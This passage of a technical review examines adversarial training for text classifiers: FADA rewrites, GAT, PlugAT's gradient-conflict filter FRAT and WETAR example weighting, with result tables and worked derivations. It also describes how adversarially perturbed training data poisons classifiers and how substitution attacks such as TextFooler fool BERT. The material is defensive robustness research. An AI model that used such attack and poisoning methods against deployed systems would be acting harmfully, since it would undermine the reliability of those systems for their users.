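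To show that classifiers can learn from these features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly every image in the new training set has the wrong label. A new network trained on this set still beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. It labelled 63.3% of the clean test images correctly when the chosen classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes a cat".

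In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) ran the closest equivalent of the SST-2 experiment. They trained networks on altered CIFAR-10 images that kept their original labels.

| Training images | Labels | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.6 |
| With random noise | Original | 90.5 |
| Adversarial | Original | 6.3 |
| Adversarial | Class predicted by the attacked network | 75.7 |

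Random noise of the same maximum size did little damage, so the images' unfamiliar look cannot explain the collapse. The mistakes also depended on which class the attack had targeted. When the attack had pushed images of dogs towards "cat", the new network labelled clean images of cats as dogs.

With two labels, the relabelling experiment needs no extra training run. If every rewrite fooled the attacked classifier, then giving each one the predicted label swaps "positive" and "negative" throughout the training set. Training would go the same way with the names exchanged, and clean accuracy would be about 85% instead of 15%. The SST-2 rewrites therefore contain a lot of information about sentiment, and that information matches the attacked classifier's labels better than the original ones.

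Some of that information could come from real changes in meaning. If "tepid" replaces "warm", a person may also call the review negative. But in Jin and colleagues' test with human judges, the great majority of TextFooler's rewrites kept their label. If the SST-2 rewrites were similar, wrong labels would be much too rare to reverse a classifier's predictions.

Adversarial examples don't all have to work through features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for such examples. A training set consisting only of these bugs should not teach a new classifier a consistent, reversed version of the task, so the 15% result suggests that many of the SST-2 rewrites are not bugs, though it cannot show which ones.

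### What the experiment says about ordinary augmentation

The two training sets differ in more than their distance from the boundary. The attacked classifier's predictions match every label in the FADA set and none in the set of flipped rewrites. A new classifier that only learned to imitate those predictions would do very well after training on the FADA set and terribly after training on the flipped rewrites. The contrast between the two sets is therefore much sharper than it would be in normal use, where the training data also includes clean text.

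The same kind of rewrites lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points when the training set also included clean text. Fowl and colleagues saw the same pattern in images. When half the training set was clean and half adversarial, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.5% after training on the clean half alone. When only a tenth was clean, adding the adversarial images raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%. Clean examples evidently stop the classifier from learning the reversed associations, or at least from applying them to clean inputs.

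The fall to 15% is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a boundary filter can recover, because almost none had been lost in this set-up. A filter might recover more where augmentation reduces accuracy more, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment on SST-2, but Zhu, Gu and colleagues did not test FADA under such conditions.

### Adding perturbations to word vectors

FADA examples lie close to the boundary, which makes them a convenient starting point for embedding-space adversarial training. Zhu, Gu and colleagues call the combination geometry-aware adversarial training, or GAT. (*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) is a different method, for images, which counts the ascent steps that an example needs to reach the boundary and weights it accordingly.)

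GAT generates the FADA texts once, before training. In each batch, it then perturbs the word vectors of both the clean text, $X$, and the FADA text, $X_f$, and minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)+L\big(f_\theta(X_f+\delta_f),y\big)$$

The first term covers clean text, the second covers perturbed clean text, and the third covers perturbed FADA text. The word substitutions have already moved $X_f$ most of the way to the boundary, so the perturbation $\delta_f$ should need only a few ascent steps to reach it.

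That could save a lot of computation. FreeLB++ with 30 steps makes 300 forward and backward passes for each training sentence over ten epochs. TextFooler needed an average of 73 queries per sentence to attack the undefended SST-2 classifier, and each query is only a forward pass. If attacking the training set takes a similar number of queries per sentence, preparing the FADA texts would take much less computation than the steps it might replace.

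Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested the parts of GAT separately on SST-2. FGM is a method that takes a single ascent step.

| Added rewrites | Training on word vectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.4 | 38.5 |
| None | FGM | 92.5 | 39.6 |
| None | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary augmentation | None | 92.2 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary augmentation | FGM | 91.3 | 42.7 |
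| Ordinary augmentation | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 90.9 | 51.5 |
| FADA | None | 92.7 | 44.4 |
| FADA | FGM | 92.8 | 49.0 |
| FADA | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 92.7 | 53.8 |

FADA beats ordinary augmentation in both columns in all three comparisons. When FADA is used alone, its advantage in clean accuracy is 0.5 points, or about four sentences, which could easily be chance. With 30 steps of FreeLB++, the advantage grows to 1.8 points, or about 16 sentences. This result is the best evidence for the method, because the filter recovers clean accuracy without making the classifier easier to fool.

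Adding FADA to FreeLB++, however, lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises accuracy under TextBugger by 6.4. The combination makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 10% of the texts, so a developer who expects fewer attacks would do better with FreeLB++ alone.

The ablation also raises a problem for the boundary explanation. FADA examples start one word short of the boundary, and FreeLB++ then takes 30 steps without a projection, so many of them probably cross it. GAT has no rule to prevent this, and Zhu, Gu and colleagues suggest stopping at the boundary as future work. Yet clean accuracy is 92.7% with or without the 30 steps. Either crossing the boundary in this way is fairly harmless, or the classifier has learned the FADA texts so well that 30 steps are not enough to cross it.

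FADA may instead help because its edits are smaller. If an attack changes two words, restoring one halves both the edit and the opportunities to damage the text. Restoring the first changed word instead of the last would be a useful comparison. If it worked equally well, the decision boundary would explain little of the benefit.

### Results on two datasets and three models

The main results cover GAT with one, ten and thirty ascent steps.

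| Training method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| Augmentation | 92.2 | 46.7 | 91.4 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| GAT with FGM, 1 step | 92.8 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| GAT with FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.2 | 49.5 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| GAT with FreeLB++, 30 steps | 92.7 | 52.5 | 92.4 | 59.0 |

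GAT with 30 steps gives the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets and keeps clean accuracy above that of ordinary training. On IMDB, the one-step version does almost as well as the 30-step version and much better than the ten-step version. Zhu, Gu and colleagues say that the strong one-step result needs further study. Variation between training runs may partly explain it.

The one-step version is less effective against attacks that search over combinations of substitutions. Under PSO, one such attack, it labelled 29.9% of SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 31.4% for ordinary augmentation, 38.4% for FreeLB++ with 50 steps and 39.7% for GAT with 30 steps. So the FADA texts can replace most of the ascent steps against some attacks but not all.

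GAT does not always preserve clean accuracy either. With RoBERTa on SST-2, the one-step version lowered it from 93.0% to 91.4%, or about 14 more misclassified sentences, while the 30-step version raised it to 93.2%. With DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training. The one-step version raised accuracy under TextFooler only slightly, from 53.7% to 54.6%, while the 30-step version raised it to 60.4%.

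These figures all come from the group that proposed the method. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a later paper, compares its own method with PGD, TAVAT, InfoBERT and Flooding-X, but not with GAT. In the independent test on images, Pang and colleagues used a stronger attack and found a drawback that had not appeared in the original evaluation. A similar test of GAT would be useful.

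### The boundary moves during training

FADA measures each text against the classifier that the developer attacked beforehand. GAT then trains a new classifier whose boundary keeps changing, so a text that was just inside the old boundary may be far inside the new one, or outside it. In the SST-2 experiment, the new classifier soon labelled nearly all the FADA texts correctly. By then, many of them were probably too easy to improve the classifier much.

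Friendly adversarial training avoids this problem because it applies its stopping rule to the current network in every batch. This requires no extra computation and even saves some ascent steps. FADA would have to attack every training text repeatedly to do the same. Zhu, Gu and colleagues use fixed rewrites to save computation and acknowledge that this choice could make the method fail as the boundary changes.

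### A correct prediction does not guarantee a correct label

FADA checks only whether the attacked classifier still predicts the original label, so a rewrite can pass even if its meaning has changed. For example, TextFooler changes three words when it rewrites "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" as "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". If "motorbike" was the last substitution, FADA would restore "ride" and train the classifier to label "a baffling and surprisingly sappy ride" as positive. The positive label would be much easier to defend if "baffling" was the last substitution, because FADA would then restore "riveting".

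The rule works worst when the classifier already ignores words that matter to the label. It would keep the old label on every text that fooled BERT in Chen and colleagues' antonym tests. FADA does not use antonyms on purpose, but substitution attacks sometimes introduce them by mistake.

Like PLAT's label filter, FADA can undo valid rewrites, such as a change from "film" to "movie" that flips the prediction. The ablation suggests that losing these rewrites matters little on SST-2, since FADA made the classifier harder to fool than ordinary augmentation did. A label check could keep valid rewrites that cross the boundary and remove damaged ones that stay on the right side, but Zhu, Gu and colleagues did not compare FADA with a label check or combine the two.

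## Rejecting perturbations whose gradients conflict with the clean example

FADA uses the classifier's prediction as a sign that an altered text may be harmful. A more direct approach is to estimate how training on a perturbed text would affect the classifier's performance on the clean original, and to weaken the perturbation if that performance would get worse. Zheng and colleagues built this kind of filter into PlugAT and called it forgetting restricted adversarial training (FRAT). "Forgetting" means that a network tends to get worse at an old task when trained on a new one. In FRAT, the old task is labelling clean text and the new one is labelling perturbed text.

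FRAT works on perturbed word vectors, so it can filter examples that no person or grammar checker could read.

### Training a module around a frozen classifier

Ordinary adversarial training changes all 109 million parameters of BERT. PlugAT leaves a finished BERT classifier unchanged and trains 9.9 million new parameters in two parts:

- The input plugin consists of five extra word vectors placed before those of the text. They correspond to no real words, but every layer of BERT processes them along with the text.
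- The attention plugin adds 35 vectors to each attention layer, where BERT combines information from different words. During training, a small two-layer network generates these vectors, because training them directly is sensitive to the learning rate and starting values.

A developer can remove the module at any time and get back the original classifier, with its original clean accuracy.

### How one training step affects another text

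The gradients in an ascent step show how the loss changes with the perturbation. FRAT uses gradients that show how the loss changes with the trainable parameters $\phi$. Let $g$ be this gradient for the clean text $X$, and $g'$ the gradient for its perturbed version $X'$. A training step on the perturbed text with learning rate $\tau$ changes the parameters from $\phi$ to $\phi-\tau g'$. If the step is small, the loss on the clean text changes by

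$$L(X,\phi-\tau g')-L(X,\phi)\approx-\tau\,g^\top g'$$

Suppose $g=(2,1)$, $g'=(-1,0.5)$ and $\tau=0.01$. The dot product is $-1.5$, so training on the perturbed text raises the clean loss by about 0.015. If $g'$ were $(1,-0.5)$ instead, the clean loss would fall by the same amount.

With no perturbation, the two gradients are identical, so their dot product is the squared length of $g$, which cannot be negative. A perturbation is harmful by this measure only if it turns the gradient by more than 90 degrees.

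*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives the same approximation when it describes TracIn, a method that sums such changes over training to find which training examples affected a prediction.

### The influence formula and its shortcut

Zheng and colleagues derive their test from influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how a fully trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\hat\phi_\lambda$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss plus an extra $\lambda L(X',\phi)$. At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\lambda$ gives

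$$\frac{d\hat\phi_\lambda}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi L(X',\hat\phi)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The chain rule then gives the influence of the perturbed text on the clean one:

$$F(X',X)=\frac{dL(X,\hat\phi_\lambda)}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=0}=-\nabla_\phi L(X,\hat\phi)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi L(X',\hat\phi)$$

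If $F$ is above zero, giving the perturbed text more weight raises the clean loss, so the perturbed text is harmful. For 9.9 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 98 trillion entries, so Zheng and colleagues leave it out:

$$F(X',X)\approx-\nabla_\phi L(X,\hat\phi)^\top\nabla_\phi L(X',\hat\phi)$$

This is the dot-product test from the single training step, without the learning rate. The paper misprints both formulas. The definition of $F$ has a prime on the clean input, which would make it the loss of a perturbed text. The approximation lacks the second gradient symbol, which would make $F$ a vector instead of a number.

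The shortcut is common, and *Influence Tuning* (2021) describes it too. But leaving out the Hessian can change the sign of $F$. Suppose $g=(1,1)$ and $g'=(1,-0.5)$. The dot product is 0.5, so $F$ is $-0.5$ and the perturbed text seems helpful. If the loss curves ten times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, the full formula gives $F=-(0.1-0.5)=0.4$, and the text seems harmful.

Zheng and colleagues justify the shortcut by citing *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), which examines how closely simple and complex methods agree in ranking training examples. Even close agreement on rankings would only weakly support FRAT, because FRAT needs the right sign for each pair of texts.

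For a filter that runs during training, though, the dot product may be more appropriate than the full formula. The dot product predicts the effect of the next step, while the full formula assumes that the model has already reached a minimum and predicts the effect of retraining to a new one. However, PlugAT trains with the AdamW optimiser, which scales the step for each parameter separately, so the actual step doesn't follow the gradient exactly. This can also change the sign of the effect.

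### Going back one step

FRAT runs the test after every ascent step:

1. Start from a small random perturbation of the text's word vectors.
2. Take one ascent step of length 0.03, and shrink the perturbation if it is longer than 0.1.
3. Compute $F$ for the perturbed text and the clean text.
4. If $F$ is zero or below, keep the new perturbation and take the next step, up to the maximum $K$. If $F$ is above zero, go back to the previous perturbation and stop.
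5. Train the module on the text with the final perturbation and its original label.

Like friendly adversarial training, this weakens a harmful example instead of throwing it away.

The experiments use $K=2$, so the rule has few options. If $F$ is positive after the second ascent step, the module trains on the result of the first. The pseudocode doesn't define what happens if $F$ is positive after the first step. It stores the result of that step as perturbation number 0, overwriting the random start, so going back would require a perturbation number $-1$. The natural fix is to return to the random start and train on the clean text plus random noise. Either way, a rejection moves the perturbation back by at most 0.03.

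Zheng and colleagues also leave unclear whether they average the parameter gradients from all ascent steps. They say their strategy is similar to FreeLB, which does this, but their pseudocode updates the module only once, from the final perturbation. If they do average, a rejected perturbation could still affect training unless they leave out its gradient.

### What the test measures in the output layer

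Zheng and colleagues save computation by calculating $F$ from the parameters of "the last linear layer" only, but the paper does not specify which layer. It could be BERT's output layer, which converts the final hidden vector into one score per label. PlugAT freezes that layer, so its gradient would only be a stand-in for the gradients of the trained module. The phrase could also mean the last layer of the small network that generates the attention vectors.

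If it is the output layer, the test becomes very simple. The following derivation does not appear in the PlugAT paper. Let $h$ be the final hidden vector of the clean text and $W$ the weights of the output layer, with no bias term. The scores are $Wh$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p$. Let $e$ be the error vector, which is $p$ with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $e\,h^\top$. Writing $e'$ and $h'$ for the perturbed text, the dot product of the two gradients splits into two factors:

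$$F=-(e^\top e')\,(h^\top h')$$

Both texts have the same label. The two error vectors each have a negative or zero entry for that label and probabilities for every other label, so the product of their entries for any label is at least zero. The factor $e^\top e'$ is the sum of these products, so it cannot be negative, and $F$ can be positive only when $h^\top h'$ is negative.

Suppose the clean text has the hidden vector $h=(1,0.5)$, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the clean text and 0.3 for the perturbed text. With two labels, the error vectors are $(-0.1,0.1)$ and $(-0.7,0.7)$, and their dot product is 0.14. The table shows the result for two possible hidden vectors of the perturbed text.

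| Hidden vector $h'$ | $h^\top h'$ | $F$ without a bias | $F$ with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.95 | −0.133 | −0.273 |
| (−0.9, 0.2) | −0.80 | +0.112 | −0.028 |

Without a bias, FRAT accepts the perturbation with $h'=(0.8,0.3)$ and rejects the one with $h'=(-0.9,0.2)$, although the classifier gets both wrong with the same confidence. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.3 to 0.01 would not change either decision. It would make $F$ more negative for $h'=(0.8,0.3)$, so that perturbation would count as more helpful.

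In this form, the test measures the similarity between the classifier's own hidden vectors, so it cannot detect a wrong label. A perturbation that reverses the meaning of a review still passes if it rotates the hidden vector by less than 90 degrees. Many networks have hidden values that are never negative, and in those the test would never reject anything. The final hidden values in a standard BERT classifier lie between −1 and 1, so rejections are possible.

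Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) describe the general pattern behind this result in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. Several influence measures split into terms for how sensitive the loss is to the model's output on each text and a term for how similarly the model represents the two texts.

### Biases, batches and other clean texts

An output layer usually has a bias, a number added to each score. Its gradient is the error vector itself, which adds $e^\top e'$ to the dot product:

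$$F=-(e^\top e')\,(h^\top h'+1)$$

With the bias included, the filter rejects a perturbation only if $h^\top h'$ is below −1, which reverses the decision on $h'=(-0.9,0.2)$ in the example. In a real BERT model, $h$ has 768 entries and $h^\top h'$ can be far larger than 1, so the bias probably matters much less.

Harm to other clean texts is a bigger problem, because FRAT compares a perturbed text only with its own original, while clean accuracy depends on all clean texts. Suppose the text in the example is a positive review with perturbed hidden vector (0.8, 0.3), and the dataset contains a clean negative review with hidden vector (0.6, 0.9). If the classifier gives the negative review's correct label a probability of 0.9, its error vector is $(0.1,-0.1)$. The dot product with the perturbed text's error vector is −0.14 and the dot product of the hidden vectors is 0.75, so $F$ is +0.105. Training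 on the perturbed positive review would help the review it came from but harm the negative one.

One would expect wrong labels to do damage this way. In the earlier example, the clean texts most at risk are the negative reviews containing "unremarkable", not the positive reviews the attack started from.

A developer can account for some of this harm by summing the gradients over a whole batch before taking the dot product. Suppose the batch also contains a perturbed version of the negative review, with hidden vector (1.0, 0.1) and a probability of 0.3 for the correct label. The table gives $F$, without a bias, for each combination.

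| Clean text | Perturbed positive review | Perturbed negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | −0.133 | +0.147 |
| Negative review | +0.105 | −0.097 |

Each perturbed review passes when compared with its own original, but the four values sum to about +0.022, so a test on summed gradients would reject the batch. Summing can also let a harmful text through if the other texts in the batch outweigh it.

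The pseudocode runs the test inside a loop over batches, but Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they calculate $F$ for each text or for the whole batch. With their batch sizes of 16 or 32, a test on summed gradients would stop the ascent for every text in the batch at once. It could still preserve clean accuracy better than a test on each text, because it accounts for harm to more than one clean text.

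### PlugAT's results

The first ablation row in the next table shows the complete method on the SST-2 development set. In each of the other ablation rows, Zheng and colleagues removed one component. "Queries" is the average number of times TextFooler had to query the classifier per text.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 | 126.5 |
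| Without FRAT | 91.5 | 21.5 | 128.2 |
| Without the input plugin | 92.1 | 16.7 | 114.6 |
| Without the attention plugin | 91.9 | 6.3 | 101.2 |

FRAT raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7. That is about ten fewer misclassified sentences on clean text and six more under attack. These are small differences for a single comparison, but if they are real, the trade is a good one. By the same arithmetic as before, leaving FRAT out would reduce total mistakes only if attackers altered more than 61% of the texts.

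Zheng and colleagues don't report how often FRAT rejected a perturbation. The difference in clean accuracy is hard to attribute to the filter if rejections were rare. If they were common, much of the gain could come from training on weaker perturbations, whether or not the gradient test rejected the right ones.

Without FRAT, the module lowered clean accuracy by one point compared with the undefended classifier. PGD, which also had no such filter, raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points when used to train all of BERT on the same dataset. The drop that FRAT repaired may therefore come partly from training a small module around a frozen classifier. Zheng and colleagues did not test FRAT with adversarial training of the whole model, so it is unclear how much FRAT would help there.

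The main comparison covers both datasets and three attacks.

| Dataset and method | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary training | 92.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 26.3 |
| SST-2, PGD | 92.9 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 43.4 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 93.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 42.4 |
| SST-2, InfoBERT | 92.1 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 40.3 |
| SST-2, PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 41.8 |
| IMDB, ordinary training | 94.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 25.8 |
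| IMDB, PGD | 94.6 | 34.5 | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| IMDB, FreeLB | 94.7 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 36.0 |
| IMDB, InfoBERT | 95.2 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 43.6 |
| IMDB, PlugAT | 93.9 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 44.7 |

PlugAT has the highest accuracy under attack in five of the six comparisons, all but TextBugger on SST-2. It also trained about four times as fast as PGD on SST-2 and six times as fast on IMDB. Removing FRAT slightly increased robustness, so the robustness comes from the module.

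On IMDB, PlugAT was the only defence that lowered clean accuracy, by 0.3 points (about 75 reviews), even with FRAT active. There is no ablation on this dataset, so FRAT may have prevented a larger loss or may have done nothing.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the module around an SST-2 classifier and then attached it to a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. Attaching the module lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 94.2% to 93.8% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.2% to 34.0%. In the opposite direction, from IMDB to SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.4%, and accuracy under attack rose from 4.9% to 10.3%. Passing FRAT's test during training evidently does not guarantee that the module will preserve clean accuracy when attached to another classifier.

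### How reliable influence estimates are

Research on influence estimates gives some reason to doubt FRAT's reliance on one layer. Yeh and colleagues tested such estimates by removing the training examples that seemed most harmful to a given test text, retraining the model and checking whether its score for the text's correct label rose. With a small convolutional network on AG News, the score rose by 0.045 on average when they calculated influence from the first layer. It fell by 0.032 on average when they used the last layer, which means that the examples they removed as harmful in that case were helpful on average.

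Their explanation is that texts share much of their representation in the last layer. The average cosine similarity between gradients of different texts was 0.23 in that layer, compared with 0.035 in the first. As a result, many training examples have large influences that cancel each other out, so individual values are not very informative. Biases are especially prone to this because almost every example affects them. In the same network, leaving out 102 biases improved the estimates, although they were less than 0.5% of the parameters outside the word vectors.

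Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute much of this account. They added mislabelled examples to eight language datasets, including SST-2, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest estimated influence, and retrained four language models. The amount of cancellation in a layer hardly predicted how well filtering worked. On the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually gave better results than the first layer of word vectors. With ordinary averaging, however, they too found the output layer a poor choice. On Mistral 7B, it was generally the worst layer, and the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%.

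Averaging was part of the problem, because Vitel and Chhabra estimated each training example's effect on many validation texts, and a few very large values could dominate the average. When they replaced the average with a voting scheme, in which each validation text's votes went to the training examples that seemed most harmful to it, TracIn on Mistral's output layer moved from 12th place to joint first among the combinations of method and layer. If FRAT works text by text, it compares only one pair of texts and needs no average, so the evidence against the output layer is weaker in its case.

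Influence estimates can also fail whichever layer they use. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layer beat removing 30% of the examples at random when Vitel and Chhabra used ordinary averaging. They also cite 2025 experiments by Li and others in which three influence methods, including one without a Hessian, did poorly at detecting harmful training data for large language models.

The task in these experiments is harder than FRAT's. They estimate how an example affects a different text over a whole training run, while FRAT predicts how one small training step on a perturbed text affects its clean original. The approximation should be more accurate for a single small step. But a correct prediction for one step and one text may still be a poor guide to clean accuracy after ten epochs.

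### Gradient conflict in image classifiers

Later work on conflict between clean and adversarial gradients seems to have dealt mostly with images. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure the conflict in each batch as

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean images and $g_a$ the gradient on adversarial ones. This counts any difference in direction as conflict. Two gradients of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have $\mu=0.5$, although a step along either one would reduce both losses. FRAT would not react until the angle exceeded 90 degrees.

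Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the largest allowed perturbation. The conflict itself also grew roughly that way when they trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos, though the limit alone doesn't imply this. Larger perturbations also lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This may help explain why FRAT could matter more when perturbations are stronger than those produced by PlugAT's two short steps.

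Their method changes the update instead of the adversarial examples. If the cosine similarity between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ is at or below a chosen value $\gamma$, it adds enough of $g_c$ to $g_a$ to raise the update's similarity with $g_c$ to $\gamma$. For example, if $g_c=(1,0)$, $g_a=(0,1)$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the update becomes $(1.33,1)$. If the similarity is above $\gamma$, the method trains on the clean gradient alone.

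On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, clean accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 82.4% for adversarial training that gave the two losses equal weight. Accuracy under PGD rose from 47.0% to 74.4%, but this gain looks inflated because PGD probably failed to find many of the perturbations that would have fooled the network. When Xue and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.3%, while accuracy under AutoPGD, a stronger version of the attack, fell from 63.0% to 44.6%.

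Xue and colleagues suspect that some training examples cause serious gradient conflict and others do not, but they leave this question for future work. FRAT depends on the same assumption, and neither group measured how the conflict varies across examples.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, argue that angles between gradients are a poor guide because they don't show what an update does to the quantity of interest. Their method measures the effect directly:

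1. Compute three gradients for a batch of images, one on clean images, one on adversarial images, and one on adversarial images after a harmful change to the network's weights.
2. Take a small trial step along each gradient, measure how far the adversarial images move from the decision boundary (in terms of the network's scores), and undo the step.
3. Choose the mixture of the three gradients that should make the adversarial images safest, and use it for the real update.

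The shares in the mixture add up to one but can be negative. The radius $R$ limits how far they can be from equal. The share of the clean gradient soon became negative in nearly every batch, so the method subtracted that gradient. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network. AWP, the baseline, trains only on the gradient computed after the harmful weight change.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
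|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.6 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| ExGrad, $R=0.8$ | 83.8 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| ExGrad, $R=1.0$ | 81.2 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| ExGrad, $R=1.2$ | 79.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |

With the smallest radius, subtracting the clean gradient was associated with higher clean accuracy than AWP. The adversarial gradients usually point partly in the same direction as the clean one, so the complete update still tended to reduce the clean loss. Larger radii lowered clean accuracy, and the extra robustness under PGD did not carry over to AutoAttack.

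Ye and colleagues use trial steps to increase robustness, but a developer could use them to protect a text classifier's clean accuracy. The developer would take a trial step on the perturbed text, measure the loss on a sample of clean texts, and weaken the perturbation if that loss rose. The measured loss would reflect AdamW's scaling, the changes to every trained parameter and the harm to other clean texts, all of which FRAT's last-layer test can miss. A separate trial step for every text would require a lot of computation, though each step would require less with PlugAT's small module than with an update to all of BERT.

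## Weighting examples instead of discarding them

FRAT turns its estimate of harm into a yes-or-no decision. It keeps a perturbation with an $F$ of −0.001 and undoes one with an $F$ of +0.001, although the two estimates are almost the same. Weighting can instead adjust each example's influence gradually according to its estimated harm. If training multiplies each example's loss by a weight, a weight of 1 keeps the example, 0 discards it, and 0.3 reduces its contribution to the gradient to 30%.

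### When a graded weight helps

Weighting is useful when the estimate of whether an example is valid is unreliable. The label check in TaeBench, for example, probably removed more valid examples than invalid ones. Giving the removed examples a weight of 0.2 would have kept some of the benefit of the valid ones.

An intermediate weight can also help when the benefit of an example levels off as its weight increases. For example, extra weight might add less and less robustness but keep lowering clean accuracy. If benefit and harm both grew in proportion to the weight, the best weight would always be zero or the maximum. If a label is certainly wrong, any positive weight does harm, and discarding the example is simpler.

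The weights also need a basis, and the training loss is a poor one. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that loss-based methods contradict each other. Methods for wrong labels give more weight to examples with a small loss, because a large loss suggests an error, while methods for rare classes give more weight to examples with a large loss, because the model still has something to learn from them. Adversarial rewrites have a large loss by design, whether their labels are right or wrong. Ren and colleagues instead weight each training example by its estimated effect on the model's loss on a small, trusted validation set.

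### How WETAR calculates the weights

Xu and colleagues adapted this idea to text in WETAR (Weighting Examples Towards Adversarial Robustness), introduced in the 2022 paper that is the source of many of the augmentation results above. The main version of WETAR trains only on clean text and uses adversarial examples only in the validation set, where they help set the weights of the clean training examples. The weighting is meant to favor clean examples that make the classifier more robust, and the training set contains no harmful adversarial examples to remove.

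Xu and colleagues attack part of their validation set with TextFooler. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training texts and a batch of validation texts. The validation batch contains clean texts and adversarial versions of some of them.
2. Give each training text $i$ a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$, starting at zero, and write down the trial update $\theta'=\theta-\tau\nabla_\theta\sum_i\epsilon_i L_i(\theta)$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
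3. Calculate how fast the average validation loss at $\theta'$ would fall if each $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly above zero.
4. Replace negative results with zero, and divide the rest by their sum so that the weights in the batch add up to one.
5. Drop the trial update and train the classifier on the weighted batch.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient for training text $i$ and $g_v$ the average gradient for the validation batch. The result of step 3 is $\tau\,g_v^\top g_i$, and the learning rate cancels in step 4, so the weight is

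$$w_i=\frac{\max(g_v^\top g_i,\,0)}{\sum_j\max(g_v^\top g_j,\,0)}$$

If every dot product in a batch is zero or negative, all the weights are zero and the classifier does not change.

WETAR uses the same dot product as FRAT, but compares each text with a whole validation batch instead of one clean original, and uses all the trained parameters instead of one layer. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because training a network to increase the loss on an example is often unstable.

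### A batch of three

Suppose the validation batch has one clean text with gradient $(1,0.2)$ and its adversarial version with gradient $(0.2,1.4)$. The average gradient is $g_v=(0.6,0.8)$. The training batch has three clean texts.

| Training text | Gradient | Dot product, clean validation text | Dot product, adversarial version | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.5) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
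| B | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

A weight of zero discards text C for this step. Training on C would lower the loss on the clean validation text, but it would raise the loss on the adversarial version by more. C may still be correctly labeled. If the validation batch had contained only the clean text, the weights would have been 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

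With a learning rate of 0.1, the weighted step should lower the loss by about 0.12 on the clean validation text and 0.18 on the adversarial text. Equal weights would lower it by 0.10 and 0.04. C is excluded only temporarily. The classifier will have changed by the time C next appears in a batch, and C may then get a positive weight. When a filter cleans the dataset before training, as in TaeBench, the examples it removes stay out for the whole of training.

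### Choices in the validation set

WETAR comes in two versions. The static version attacks the validation texts once, before training. The dynamic version attacks them again every one or two epochs, so that the adversarial examples stay current as the classifier changes.

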